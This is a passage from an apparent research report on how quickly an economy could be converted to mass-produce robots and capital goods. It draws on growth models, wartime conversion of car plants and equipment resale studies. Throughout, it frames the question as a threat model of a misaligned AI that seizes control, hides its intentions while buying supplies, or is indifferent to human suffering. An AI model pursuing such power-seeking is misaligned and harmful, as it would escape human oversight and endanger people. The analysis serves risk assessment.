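Total output has doubled once the machine economy produces as much as the old one. If a dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY. Setting the two expressions for K equal, dividing by Y and solving for t gives

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/f)

About 13 per cent of American GDP goes into physical capital, including housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for f. With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, the formula gives 4.5 years. If investors divert only 0.1 per cent of GDP, it gives 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. A 130-fold cut in investment less than triples the wait because each halving of f adds only a little over a year. Halving the growth rate, g, to 0.3 has a stronger effect, lengthening the 4.5 years to 6.9.

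The formula can also compare the two imagined economies. If the machinery economy can put 20 per cent of its output into the seed and the housing economy only 5 per cent, the machinery economy doubles after 3.8 years and the housing economy after 6.0. The fourfold difference in capital goods therefore puts the machinery economy 2.2 years ahead, close to the 2.3 years given by the head-start formula, (ln 4)/0.6.

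A misaligned AI might not need to double the economy. If a machine economy a tenth as large as the existing one were enough, the time would fall to about 1.4 years with 13 per cent of GDP, and to 8.7 years with 0.1 per cent. An AI with access to a small flow of money could therefore build one that size within a decade, but an AI with only two years would need to control a large part of national investment.

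The seed model is too favourable to the housing economy. It treats every dollar of investment as buying exactly the right capital, but much of the 13 per cent currently pays for homes. Builders could put up factories instead, but they could not supply the machines for them.

### The transition from today's mix

Binder's fuller model allows for such shortages by tracking 71 industries separately. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. Investment can use only what remains of each good after materials for production, replacement of worn-out capital and household consumption. Binder holds household consumption of each good at today's level. He also keeps foreign trade as it is, so all additional capacity has to come from domestic production.

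The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible at the end of the period, with its sectors in the fastest-growing mix. Because the goal and all the limits are simple sums, this is a linear program, which computers can solve for the best plan even with thousands of unknowns. The turnpike theorem implies that a different final goal would change the early years very little.

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, because everything needs energy and utilities grow more slowly than the other sectors that matter most for growth. They grow more slowly because they are already a large industry, which leaves less slack to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. The last column of the table shows how long an economy already in the fastest-growing mix would take to grow eightfold, calculated from Binder's long-run rates for the same 71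 industries.

| Scenario | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple | Utilities grow eightfold | Eightfold growth from the ideal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present running hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Robots and computers at cost, present running hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Robots and computers at cost, plants running around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

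Starting from today's mix instead of the ideal one delays growth by three and a half to four years at present running hours, and by about two years if plants run around the clock. Part of this delay comes from keeping people supplied, since the ideal mix contains no consumption. The rest comes from having the wrong industries. If plants run around the clock, the United States grows as if it had started with the ideal mix but at a quarter of its actual size.

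These are the best available estimates of how much an economy's composition matters. If the housing economy resembled today's America and the machinery economy had the ideal mix, an AI in the housing economy would reach the same output two to four years later than one in the machinery economy. A gap that long could also decide a contest between rivals. Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production when the economy doubles every year.

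Machinery and metal output double sooner than electricity output, though. They take only months, because the country makes so little of them now compared with what rapid growth requires. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots goes from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds this broadly comparable with a separate estimate by the research group Epoch AI. An AI that needed millions of robots could therefore have them well before the economy as a whole had changed much.

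### Building time and saving

In the model so far, new factories start producing as soon as someone pays for them. Most large factories take one or two years to build. The fastest take about six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay between spending and production is shorter than the building time, because the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. Binder thinks an automated economy might have an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital, which would lengthen the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about four.

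Saving matters less than one might expect. The next table gives the time for utilities to double with plants running around the clock.

| Share of GDP invested | No building delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| Up to 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Up to 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With no delay, utilities double in under six years even if people consume 80 per cent of output. Investing more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the capital-goods industries are then expanding as fast as they physically can. A misaligned AI that kept all additional output for itself would grow only slightly faster than a society that consumed half of it.

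An AI willing to push consumption below today's level might not have to wait as long. Binder lets the planner postpone purchases of durable goods, which makes almost no difference, but allows no other cut in consumption. Cutting off consumers would immediately free electricity, freight and fuel for the capital-goods industries. In the example based on Weitzman's shared industries, this cut the wait from 4.2 years to 2.1. Binder may therefore overestimate the wait for an AI that had already seized control, did not care how people lived, and no longer needed them as workers.

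### Why old capital hardly helps

Binder finds that demolishing and reusing old capital saves a few months at most, and this result covers repurposing as well as scrapping. In the model, tearing down a car factory returns a fraction of the construction work, machinery and other components that went into it. The returned construction can represent either rubble or a whole building that a new owner takes over. The fraction recovered reflects how well old assets suit their new uses.

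Salvage does so little partly because people are still using most of the capital, and partly because the surplus is mostly housing, which took a lot of construction work to build but contains no machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix, construction's share of output rises about fourfold while machinery's rises 16-fold, so pulling down houses would at best relieve the shortage of construction, which is the milder of the two.

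Fast growth also limits how much a one-off addition of capital can achieve. Suppose that salvage added a fifth to the useful capital of an economy growing at 0.71 a year, Binder's long-run rate for the around-the-clock case. Without salvage, the economy would have built that much in (ln 1.2)/0.71 years, or about three months. At 3 per cent a year, the same addition would save about six years. Repurposing seems important to people in slowly growing economies because new construction takes so long to match what already exists.

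In Binder's model, the economy changes mainly through new investment, while most of the old capital stock stays where it is. This supports the scale view's conclusion that any large economy can change its mix of industries within years, but not the idea, often paired with it, that this would happen by converting buildings such as shopping centres. A government that tried to slow a future AI by making buildings hard to convert would delay it by a few months at most. Keeping the machinery industry small would delay it longer, but would considerably hurt everyone who wanted machinery.

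Robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, so Shulman's converted car plants could multiply the early supply of robots while barely changing Binder's electricity figures.

### Faster growth with known methods

In 2017, industry used methods suited to an economy where labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods without using new technology. His central estimate is a long-run growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

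He is most confident about savings on things that firms buy only because they employ people. Mines would not need canteens, lorries would not need cabs, and most offices would have no purpose. Removing these raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, after allowing for building times.

Other gains are less certain. Robots and computers could do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the wage, so many industries would do better with more labour and less specialised equipment. They would also choose cheaper, less durable machines, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total stock for almost all of its life. Better management could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Together with the savings on human needs, these changes raise the rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 if engineers could make capital goods as cheaply as Binder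 thinks might be possible. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the limits behind the higher figure, and no measurements support them.

Old tables support the same conclusion. The rate at which the American economy could grow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machinery and so needed more capital for each unit of output. A 1947 steel mill that needed fifty workers but less equipment would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill that needed five workers. Binder found 97 goods that he could compare across the decades and used a linear program to choose the best production method for each from those used in five years between 1947 and 2017. He gets a rate of 1.12 when he includes only goods that he could compare in physical units such as tonnes and removes the human overheads. Including the other goods and gains raises the rate to between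 1.69 and 1.84.

Building time becomes a tighter limit as growth speeds up. If capital could grow at rate r without delays, but each new machine waits τ years before it produces anything, then growth satisfies

g = r·e^(−gτ)

With a half-year delay, growth is 0.70 when r is 1 and only 1.13 when r is 2. More efficient machines alone would not produce a doubling every few weeks.

An engineer who commented on the third part suggests a way around this. They had separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate itself in about a year. The estimate fell to about five weeks if the shop ran around the clock, used shorter-lived equipment and, most importantly, made everything five times smaller, because small machines work faster. The tiny shop could later build full-sized machines. The engineer describes the analysis as much cruder than Binder's, and it is best read as a suggestion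 of how far general-purpose machine tools might go in principle.

Faster growth shortens the delay caused by a poor starting mix. A fourfold shortfall delays the economy by about two years at a growth rate of 0.71 and by 1.1 years at 1.28. But the third part gives long-run rates and no new transition times. An economy that switched to new methods would also need different equipment from what it has now, so its initial shortfall might be more than fourfold.

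### Shortages inside an industry

The transition model treats all machinery as one good, so a tractor factory counts as capacity for making lathes. Suppose the machinery industry makes $95 worth of tractors and air conditioners for every $5 worth of machine tools. In the model, the full $100 can equip new factories from the first day. If only the $5 were suitable, machine-tool output would have to double more than four times to reach $100. Machine-tool makers could grow faster than the rest of the economy, and some tractor plants could switch to making machine tools, but the early part of the transition would still take longer than the model implies.

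Using more detailed tables would only partly solve this. With 398 industries, the best path was too slow to compute in practice, and the capital figures still come from only about 70 broad groups, so makers of quite different products share the same estimate. Coarse tables make long-run growth look slower (0.57 a year instead of 0.61 with free labour), but they can make growth during the transition look faster by hiding a shortage.

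Readers raised advanced chips as an example. Replying under his forum name, djbinder, he wrote that chips are too small a part of total capital to hold back an economy that already has the right mix, and that a larger industry could make up for long delivery times. He also doubted that chips would hold back the transition, but he had not looked into it closely and acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck within a larger sector. This is a serious gap when considering a misaligned AI, which depends on chips more directly than the rest of the economy does.

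The data are also nine years old, because the government takes years to assemble its most detailed tables and the latest describe 2017. Their age matters little for the long-run rate, because production methods change slowly, but the starting mix may have changed since. Binder expects it to change much more before AI can do all human work, as firms invest in automation and capital goods, and he says this would shorten the transition. He thereby concedes the composition view's main point, that the kind of growth before full automation affects how long the rest of the conversion takes.

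### Full automation from the first day

Binder measures all his times from the day AI and robots can do every job, and he assumes the automated economy works smoothly from then on. He acknowledges that investors might take a while to redirect their capital and that early construction might go slowly while robots learn the work.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect a much more gradual start. In their growth model, automation spreads from task to task at a pace based on historical data. Growth accelerates only slowly because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The tasks that people still do limit total output even after machines have taken over most of the work, whereas Binder's model has no such tasks.

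Binder replies that the limit would still allow a lot of growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the last tasks by then. His argument is convincing if most people could learn the remaining tasks. It is less convincing if those tasks need the tacit knowledge that Lee worries about, because workers from other jobs cannot quickly replace a few thousand experts in chip-making equipment.

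Partial automation could also bring the conversion forward. Davidson and Hadshar argue in their Forethought essay that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots took over the work. Much of the rebuilding might then already be complete when the period Binder measures begins.

The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview objected that Binder's work shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Binder more or less accepts this. In the first part of the series, he writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. The objection matters less for this report, because a misaligned AI is dangerous mainly if AI becomes very capable. But full automation could still come long after the first AI able to seize power, and Binder's times would then not apply to that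 AI.

### An ideal planner

The planner in the model knows what every industry needs, foresees every shortage and faces no lawsuits or elections. Real investors duplicate one another's projects, and governments protect existing firms. Binder's times are therefore close to the fastest possible with the methods he assumes. They apply better to an AI that openly controlled a whole economy than to a market. They do not apply to an AI that had to hide its intentions, because it could not order industries to follow the computed plan.

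Binder argues in his interview with Moorhouse, and in more detail in his essay, that competition makes restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the next state, and if one country held back, another would soon have a far larger industrial base. This makes a permanent halt unlikely, but some governments might still move more slowly than the model's planner.

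Binder also accepts that firms might take some years to adopt the new systems. Since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error". That is reasonable for forecasting when the explosion will happen, but for a misaligned AI with a three-year window, the same delay could determine whether it has the factories in time.

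## How fast industry has been converted in war and emergency

Binder's planner foresees every shortage and meets no resistance. Governments that redirected industry in wartime had neither advantage, so their records show how long conversion takes in practice. The important dates are when the government decided to convert, when the first output appeared, and when production reached high volume. The amount of old equipment that stayed in use also matters, because a government that builds new plants is recomposing its economy rather than repurposing it.

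American car makers are the most complete example of conversion, and the closest to Shulman's idea of car plants making robots. Wanek (2026) chose them for *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of conversion, because none of them made military equipment before 1939 and the whole industry later switched entirely to making it.

### The plan for 500 aircraft a day

In December 1940, while the United States was still at peace, Walter Reuther, head of the General Motors department of the car workers' union, proposed building fighter aircraft with the car industry's idle capacity. Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, told radio listeners that the industry used half its maximum capacity over the year and that the other half could make aircraft. The Auckland Star (1940) reported the claims that his union federation was taking to President Roosevelt. The federation said the idle plants could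 build 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year, after six months' preparation. It put their spare capacity at four million cars a year, more than the six other leading powers made together.

This was an early form of the scale view. Like Shulman's calculation, it was an inference about what an industry could make, based on how much it already made.

Defence production experts soon called Reuther's plan impractical. The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) gave as reasons the shortages of machine tools and aluminium, and the other defence work that car plants had already taken on. Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, put the manufacturers' case in a public debate with Reuther in March 1942, recorded in *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942). He complained that Reuther had never specified the aircraft's size, engine or armament. He said the armed services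 needed 35 to 40 types, and that the government's 1943 target for all of them was smaller than the number of fighters in Reuther's plan. He added that wings and fuselages differed so much from car bodies that very few of the industry's heavy presses could be used.

Engines looked more promising because both industries machined crankshafts and connecting rods, but the aircraft parts could take much more work. In *Conversion for War*, a 1942 engineering paper, Geschelin counted 93 machining operations on the connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine and 25 on a Cadillac's. The crankshafts were closer, with 80 operations for the Allison and 62 for the Cadillac. A *Harper's* article filed with *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* called the figure of 500 planes a day ridiculous, because Detroit lacked certain key tools and skills in late 1940. Ford began making aircraft engines in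 a specially built plant in 1941, and its first tests showed that car workers found the finer tolerances hard to meet.

Both sides had their own interests to protect. Reuther wanted a nine-member board to run aircraft production, with three seats for labour, and executives saw this as an attack on managerial power, according to The Nation's *Time for Another Reuther Plan*. They also had cars to sell. Time's *Autos* reports that even in 1941 the companies agreed to cut the next year's car production by only one-fifth. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, also feared the cost of converting to war production and back, according to EBSCO's history of the industry.

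Nobody tried Reuther's plan as he proposed it, but even the whole country never reached his figure. American industry built about 9,000 military aircraft of all kinds, or 300 a day, in March 1944, its best month. Many were bombers that weighed several times as much as a fighter. Reuther's total was therefore less far-fetched by weight than by number, but his six-month timetable was much too short.

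### After Pearl Harbor

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the argument over whether to convert. The government stopped civilian car production, and the last cars left the lines in February 1942. At a conference for trade-press editors on 13 February, Philip Reed, who ran the War Production Board's industry branches, said that "by and large, the tools aren't adapted for the work" (*Converting Industry*, 1942). New machine tools could not fill the gap because other plants had already claimed those in the scarcest categories. Officials therefore planned to search the shops of closing industries for machines that would together make a usable set.

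This process put old machines to new uses but did not keep the factories around them intact. A photograph caption at the Detroit Public Library describes a Hudson car plant before and after conversion. Workers had removed the car equipment and moved in rows of machines to make aircraft parts. Hudson had used many of these machines to make cars and then adapted them. Geschelin likewise describes car plants converting with virtually no new machine tools. Both accounts come from within the industry, which was proud of its war work, and neither gives the share of machines that proved usable. But they show that the manufacturers had been too pessimistic about individual machines, even if Wilson was right about body presses and assembly lines.

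The industry's wartime output fits this division. According to San Jose State University's account, car makers built three-quarters of the country's aircraft engines but only a tenth of its complete warplanes. An aircraft engine is much more like a car engine than a bomber's wing is like a car body.

Smaller firms made similar changes. At the conference, an editor listed a maker of orange squeezers that now made gauges and a maker of hair curlers that now made clamps for aircraft. Most of his examples were simple parts, which other companies had to design, order and fit into weapons. An official pamphlet from 1942, *Conversion*, estimated that the machines and workers behind $20 billion of the previous year's output, roughly a sixth of the national total, could convert to war production.

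How long the whole conversion took depends on the starting date. Wanek finds modest growth in war production in the first half of 1942 and rapid growth by the end of the year. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, dates the peak to late 1943. The conversion therefore took about two years from Pearl Harbor, or three and a half from May 1940, when Germany's attack on France pushed Roosevelt into large-scale rearmament.

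The earlier date is fairer because the official air force history's chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* attributes much of the later success to factories added in 1940 and 1941. The army had also begun placing small "educational orders" before the war, which paid companies to learn how to make a weapon and to suggest changes that would make it easier to mass-produce. According to Wanek, the rifle maker Winchester thought one such order let it start full production a year sooner. Even so, Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, told the editors that the country had wasted its "golden months".

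### Converted plants and Willow Run

Car makers ran both converted factories and newly built ones. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* marks the Chicago plants of Buick and Dodge, among others, as new construction. The table compares three well-documented projects.

| Project | Decision | First output | High volume | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler's tanks, near Detroit | August 1940 | April 1941 | Almost 900 tanks in December 1942 | New |
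| Ford's B-24 bombers, Willow Run | Early 1941 | September 1942 | More than 400 bombers a month in 1944 | New |
| General Motors' naval aircraft, East Coast | January 1942 | August 1942 | More than 2,000 aircraft in 1943 | Five converted plants |

In the 1942 debate, Wilson contrasted Reuther's scheme with Willow Run, which he cited as an example of practical planning. The plant was then six months away from completing a bomber. By the end of 1942 it had finished only 56, and critics called it "Will It Run?". Ford shaped many parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. The dies made identical parts very cheaply, but the air force kept changing the design, and each change could require new ones. The company also had trouble finding and housing enough workers near the plant, which stood on former farmland.

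General Motors' East Coast plants already had buildings and a trained workforce. Grumman, the aircraft company that had designed the naval planes, sent over examples held together with removable screws so that car engineers could take them apart. The first plane flew about eight months after the decision, less than half the time Willow Run took. But this comparison overstates the advantage of conversion, because the naval planes had one engine and the B-24 had four, and General Motors started a year later, when the government could give it far more support.

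Chrysler's plant further weakens the case for conversion, because it was newly built and still delivered a tank within eight months. An existing building helped, but so did a simpler product. All three projects took at least a year to go from first output to high volume. An AI that took over a suitable plant might therefore save most of the construction time but still need to train workers, correct drawings and find missing parts before it could produce at high volume.

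### Machine tools as a bottleneck

The claim that any economy can be rebuilt relies heavily on general-purpose machine tools. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) tested the related belief that during the war America had specialised machines for mass production while Germany relied on flexible ones. They compared German government surveys from 1935 and 1938 with inventories that the magazine *American Machinist* compiled every five years.

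Germany and America had much the same kinds of machines, in different proportions. In 1930, Germany had as many lathes per metalworker as America, but only about half as many automatic lathes and 42 per cent as many centreless grinders, which quickly smooth round parts such as those in engines. It had narrowed both gaps by the end of the decade. American industry also used plenty of flexible equipment, including the common turret lathe, which a skilled worker set up so that unskilled workers could repeat a sequence of cuts.

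Neither set of surveys sorted machines into general-purpose and special-purpose types. The German statisticians put about a tenth of machines in a residual category of specialised equipment in 1938, and the American inventory of 1945 listed 2.6 per cent as "other". Inventories cannot show how easily a factory could change products, since a standard lathe may have attachments designed to make a single part. But they give little support to the idea that specialised machinery kept either country from changing what it produced.

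Germany had about 990,000 machine tools in 1938, slightly more than the 941,000 the United States had in 1940. The American stock then grew to more than 1.5 million by the end of 1944. Shipments of new tools rose from $100 million a year before the war to $100 million a month between April 1942 and June 1943. Higher prices account for some of that increase, but the House Select Committee on Small Business later said that the industry had raised its output more than tenfold within three years. A tenfold rise in three years, achieved with human workers, means doubling about every 11 months.

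The American experience between 1940 and 1945 is good evidence that a country can quickly enlarge its machine-tool industry. The United States had to do so because its stock of ordinary lathes and grinders was not enough. The stock of some special types of machine tool grew much faster than the rest.

| Type of machine | Growth of American stock, 1940–45 |
|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 7.8-fold |
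| Honing and lapping machines, for very smooth surfaces | 6.7-fold |
| Gear shapers | 6.7-fold |
| Precision boring machines | 6.3-fold |
| Centreless grinders | 4.8-fold |
| All classified machine tools | 1.6-fold |

Ristuccia and Tooze call the fastest-growing types of tool "bottleneck tools", because factories could not raise output without them. A workshop full of lathes could make many of the parts for a gear-cutting machine, but it could not make gears in quantity until someone had built that machine. General-purpose tools therefore allowed factories to convert, but not immediately. Binder's model leaves out this difficulty because it treats all machinery as one good.

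Existing machines also did far more work. American metalworking output rose 3.3-fold between 1940 and 1944, while the number of machine tools rose by only about 60 per cent. Factories had stood partly idle during the Depression, so managers could add shifts before they needed more machines. A fully employed economy would have less slack, although an AI that could keep machines running all night would still find some.

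### When economic size began to tell

A large economy does not help a country that is defeated before it can convert its industry to war production. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods on this basis. Until late 1941 or 1942, Germany and Japan won enormous territories from a richer group of countries through surprise, speed and better fighting. After that, the conflict became a war of attrition, and the larger economies won.

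Before the war, the great powers that would be on the Allied side by 1942 produced 2.4 times as much as their opponents. The ratio fell to 2 in 1941 and then rose to 3.3 in 1944. The share of output they spent on the military changed much more. Harrison, in a University of Warwick lecture, puts American military spending at 2 per cent of GDP in 1940, 11 per cent in 1941, 31 per cent in 1942 and 42 per cent in 1943. Germany was already spending 23 per cent in 1939. America's economy therefore contributed rather little to the fighting for the first two years of the war.

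Large economies needed time to turn their size into weapons, and other countries' armies gave them that time. Harrison emphasises the Allies' unexpected ability to delay defeat while they mobilised. According to the National WWII Museum's *Becoming the Arsenal of Democracy*, Hitler mocked American industry in public but knew privately that Germany had to win before American industry mobilised.

Slow conversion could hinder people as well as a misaligned AI. If the AI attacked with robots and weapons that already existed, people would need time to convert industry for their defence, and an economy full of clinics and shops would slow them down. A government that kept machinery scarce to limit a future AI would have to consider whether people or the AI were likely to need it first.

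A country's level of development mattered as well as its size. China had a larger population and economy than Japan but could not mobilise them, and its economy disintegrated under attack. Poorer countries had less productive farms and weaker administrations, so moving workers and materials into arms production could leave cities without food. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, finds that differences in economic development explain most of the variation in how far countries mobilised in the two world wars. The imagined housing economy is rich, with good transport and a capable administration, so this evidence suggests it would convert much better than a poor economy with the same total output, though still not at once.

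The Soviet Union was the exception. Although it was poor and under invasion, it moved 44 per cent of its national product from civilian to military uses between 1940 and 1942, by Harrison's calculation. The fastest two-year shift in the United States was 31 or 32 per cent. Planning, coercion and a system that forced farmers to feed the towns kept the Soviet economy working, but the people in it suffered terribly. An AI that had seized a government might be equally indifferent to such suffering.

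### Converting back

At the end of the war, industry converted back to civilian production. American planners began preparing for this in July 1944, when the War Production Board allowed companies to develop civilian models and retool for them. Wanek recounts that some officials and military leaders thought this was premature because heavy fighting continued.

Car makers warned that the return to making cars would be slow. Time reported Wilson's estimate that by the following January, General Motors would have only 17 per cent of the machine tools it needed to make cars at half the prewar rate. A little over a year later, Time described one car maker that had reconverted so fast that it might soon have had to set prices before its rivals were ready. American factories made about 70,000 cars in 1945, 2.1 million in 1946 and 3.6 million in 1947, almost as many as in 1941, despite a strike that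 closed General Motors for nearly four months.

Manufacturers had thus been too pessimistic both about converting to war production and about converting back. They had reasons to be, since in 1940 they wanted to keep selling cars, and in 1944 they wanted permission and equipment to start making them again. Companies know their factories better than anyone, but their estimates of conversion time may partly reflect what they want governments to do.

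The Soviet Union attempted a similar change from 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government ordered arms factories to make more consumer goods. It planned to raise the civilian share of the defence industry's output from about 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent by 1995, but results fell well short. Ministries told aircraft and missile plants to produce food-processing machines and household goods, often at high cost and with little regard for what customers wanted. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1992 the new Russian government cut its arms purchases by about two-thirds. Many plants ended up making fewer civilian goods as well as fewer weapons.

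Poor machinery cannot explain the difference, because Soviet defence plants had first claim on good equipment and skilled engineers. They also already made all the country's television sets and most of its refrigerators. Planning alone does not explain it either, because the same system had converted tractor works into tank factories very quickly in the early 1940s.

Demand is a better explanation. In wartime, one buyer wanted as many tanks as possible and did not care much about the price. In 1945, American households had years of savings and worn-out cars, and car makers still had their dealers, suppliers and the dies for their 1942 models, so they mostly resumed making a product they knew. Soviet managers in 1988 had to guess what unfamiliar customers would buy, and many hoped that the military orders would return. After 1991, their customers had little money and their suppliers were often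 in another country.

Institutions also mattered, mainly because they determined how managers learned what to make and what happened if they failed. An American company that stayed idle lost sales to its rivals, while a Soviet plant could expect its ministry to support it. Because demand and institutions both differed, the comparison doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

An AI seeking power would have the easier of these tasks because, like a government at war, it would be a single buyer that knew what it wanted and did not have to please shoppers. The failure of Soviet conversion is therefore weak evidence of how fast such an AI could turn an economy toward robots. It is more relevant to a peaceful attempt by people to turn a robot economy back to serving households.

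### Ventilators, masks and shells

Car makers returned to emergency production during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, General Motors began working with Ventec, a small American maker of ventilators, at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The companies shipped the first machines about a month later, in mid-April, and had completed a government order for 30,000 by the beginning of September, less than six months after the decision to start.

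The conversion was impressively fast, but the plant's old machinery contributed little. Workers assembled the ventilators by hand at new benches, using a design that Ventec already sold. General Motors provided floor space, workers and, above all, purchasing staff who could persuade hundreds of suppliers to make parts quickly. By the time the order was complete, doctors were using ventilators more sparingly, and many of the machines went into storage.

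Masks were simpler still to make. BYD, a Chinese maker of cars and batteries, began designing its own mask-making machines at the end of January 2020 and was producing five million masks a day by the middle of March. China as a whole went from about 20 million a day before the pandemic to more than 100 million by the end of February. Even so, after the general-purpose work expanded, production was limited by a shortage of melt-blown fabric, the layer that filters out fine particles, because making it required specialised machines that few companies built.

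The Economics Observatory notes that governments had prepared for the Second World War for many years but were much less ready to mobilise against Covid-19. A short conversion can depend on long preparation. General Motors, for example, would have had no ventilator to make without Ventec's years of development.

Artillery shell production has grown much more slowly, although most of the technology in the shells was already familiar in 1944. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. By 2025, it was making about 40,000. The army missed its target of 100,000 a month by October of that year. In March 2023, the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it delivered only about half by the deadline.

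Making shells requires heavy forges, explosives, and facilities for handling them. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and relied on foreign suppliers. Manufacturers also hesitated to build plants for a war that might end before the plants opened, and governments were slow to offer long contracts. Once the German company Rheinmetall committed to a new shell plant at Unterlüß, it opened the plant about 18 months after breaking ground.

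This resembles the situation of a misaligned AI that had to buy things in the ordinary way without revealing its reasons. Such an AI would have to offer suppliers long contracts and high prices. This was not full mobilisation, however, because no government stopped car production to make shells.

### Urgency, labour and finished designs

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded when the need was urgent. Failed conversions are less well documented. The officials who addressed the trade press in 1942 expected many firms to close if they could not find war work, and a survey of successful plants would omit those firms. The example of shells helps correct this bias, but a handful of cases cannot establish a typical conversion time. They can show that a large industrial economy sometimes changes what it makes within two or three years, and that simpler products can take only months.

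Machines seem to have been only part of what made conversion fast. Toolmakers also altered fixtures, foremen trained newcomers, and engineers visited other companies to copy their methods. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that additional machine tools account for only about 6 per cent of the growth in American metalworking output between 1939 and 1944. More labour accounts for 40 per cent, and greater productivity, from whatever source, accounts for the rest. They recognise that this calculation understates the importance of bottleneck tools, because a factory without a gear cutter may produce nothing however many workers it has.

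An AI with willing human workers, such as Shulman's workers with headsets, could use the same abilities and might coordinate them better than the War Production Board did. An AI without human help would need robots that could improvise, so the wartime record is a poor guide to how fast it could build its first robots.

Finally, the converted factories made products that had already been designed. The B-24 first flew in 1939, Ventec's ventilator was already on sale, and the artillery shell was decades old. Even so, changes to the bomber's design disrupted Willow Run for months, and Wanek describes similar trouble across American war production. Car makers now converting plants to build robots are working with designs that still change from year to year. A forecast that applies the wartime rate to robots therefore has to add the time needed to settle on a design worth making by the million.

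## What resale prices and supply shocks show

Wartime governments converted factories with little regard to cost. In peacetime, owners sell machines they no longer need, and a machine's resale price gives some idea of how useful it is to others. Asset specificity is the share of an asset's value that is lost when it leaves its present use. If machines kept most of their value when resold, repurposing would be cheap and the scale view would look stronger. Supply shocks provide further evidence, because they force firms to manage without an input they relied on.

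### Three aircraft plants

In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) tracked the equipment of three large aerospace plants in southern California as they shut down in the 1990s. American defence purchases of aerospace equipment had more than tripled in real terms between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their old level by 1995. The plants closed because orders had fallen, so their machines were probably no worse than other firms'. Together, the plants sold over 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, for $18.7 million.

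Ramey and Shapiro compared the sale prices of 127 of the more valuable lots at one plant with their original purchase prices. After adjusting for inflation and age, they found that the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, and that widely useful machines recovered the largest share of their value.

| Equipment bought new for $100,000 | Estimated price if resold at once |
|---|---|
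| Forklifts | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | $38,000 |
| Measuring instruments | $38,000 |
| Gantry profilers | $17,000 |

Gantry profilers are machine tools, often 75 feet or more long, that cut large sections of wing and fuselage. Two very large structures, which workers had to dismantle before moving them, lost about 96 per cent of their value. The figure for ordinary machine tools is a problem for the scale view, which depends on using them to rebuild everything else, although aerospace firms use bigger and more powerful ones than most manufacturers need.

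Aerospace firms bought 24 per cent of the equipment by value, about 30 times their share of national equipment investment. Makers of metal products and machinery bought 28 per cent. Dealers bought another 23 per cent and probably resold some of it to aerospace firms. Much of the equipment therefore went to other industries, often with features that its new owners did not need. One buyer hired out a 270-mile-an-hour wind tunnel to customers such as bicycle-helmet designers, most of whom wanted only low speeds. The firms selling the equipment sold no buildings. Owners of old plants often demolish them, because removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards would cost more than a buyer would pay.

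The process took years. At the best-documented plant, output and employment fell by about three-quarters over four years before the owner decided to close. The equipment sales began 13 months later and lasted about four months. In an earlier slump, one of the plants had run at very low levels for almost a decade without selling any equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible, since an owner who expects to lose most of a machine's value by selling it has good reason to wait for orders to return. An AI that controlled the plant and did not want aircraft would have no such reason to wait, so it could skip most of the delay.

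### Why the prices were so low

A machine that is suitable for other work can still sell for a low price, because few firms want a particular large milling machine in any given month and finding them takes time. A seller who cannot wait holds an auction and accepts whatever the bidders offer. One of the plants belonged to a firm with plenty of cash, which spent four months looking for buyers before holding an auction. Aerospace firms bought 32 per cent of the plant's equipment. A heavily indebted owner with similar equipment went straight to auction and sold less than 5 per cent of it to aerospace firms.

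Ramey and Shapiro's estimates for machine tools let us separate the effect of the buyer from the effect of the sale. The table gives the implied prices in cents per dollar of replacement cost. These prices apply best to expensive machines, because cheaper ones lost a smaller share of their value.

| Buyer | Public auction | Private sale |
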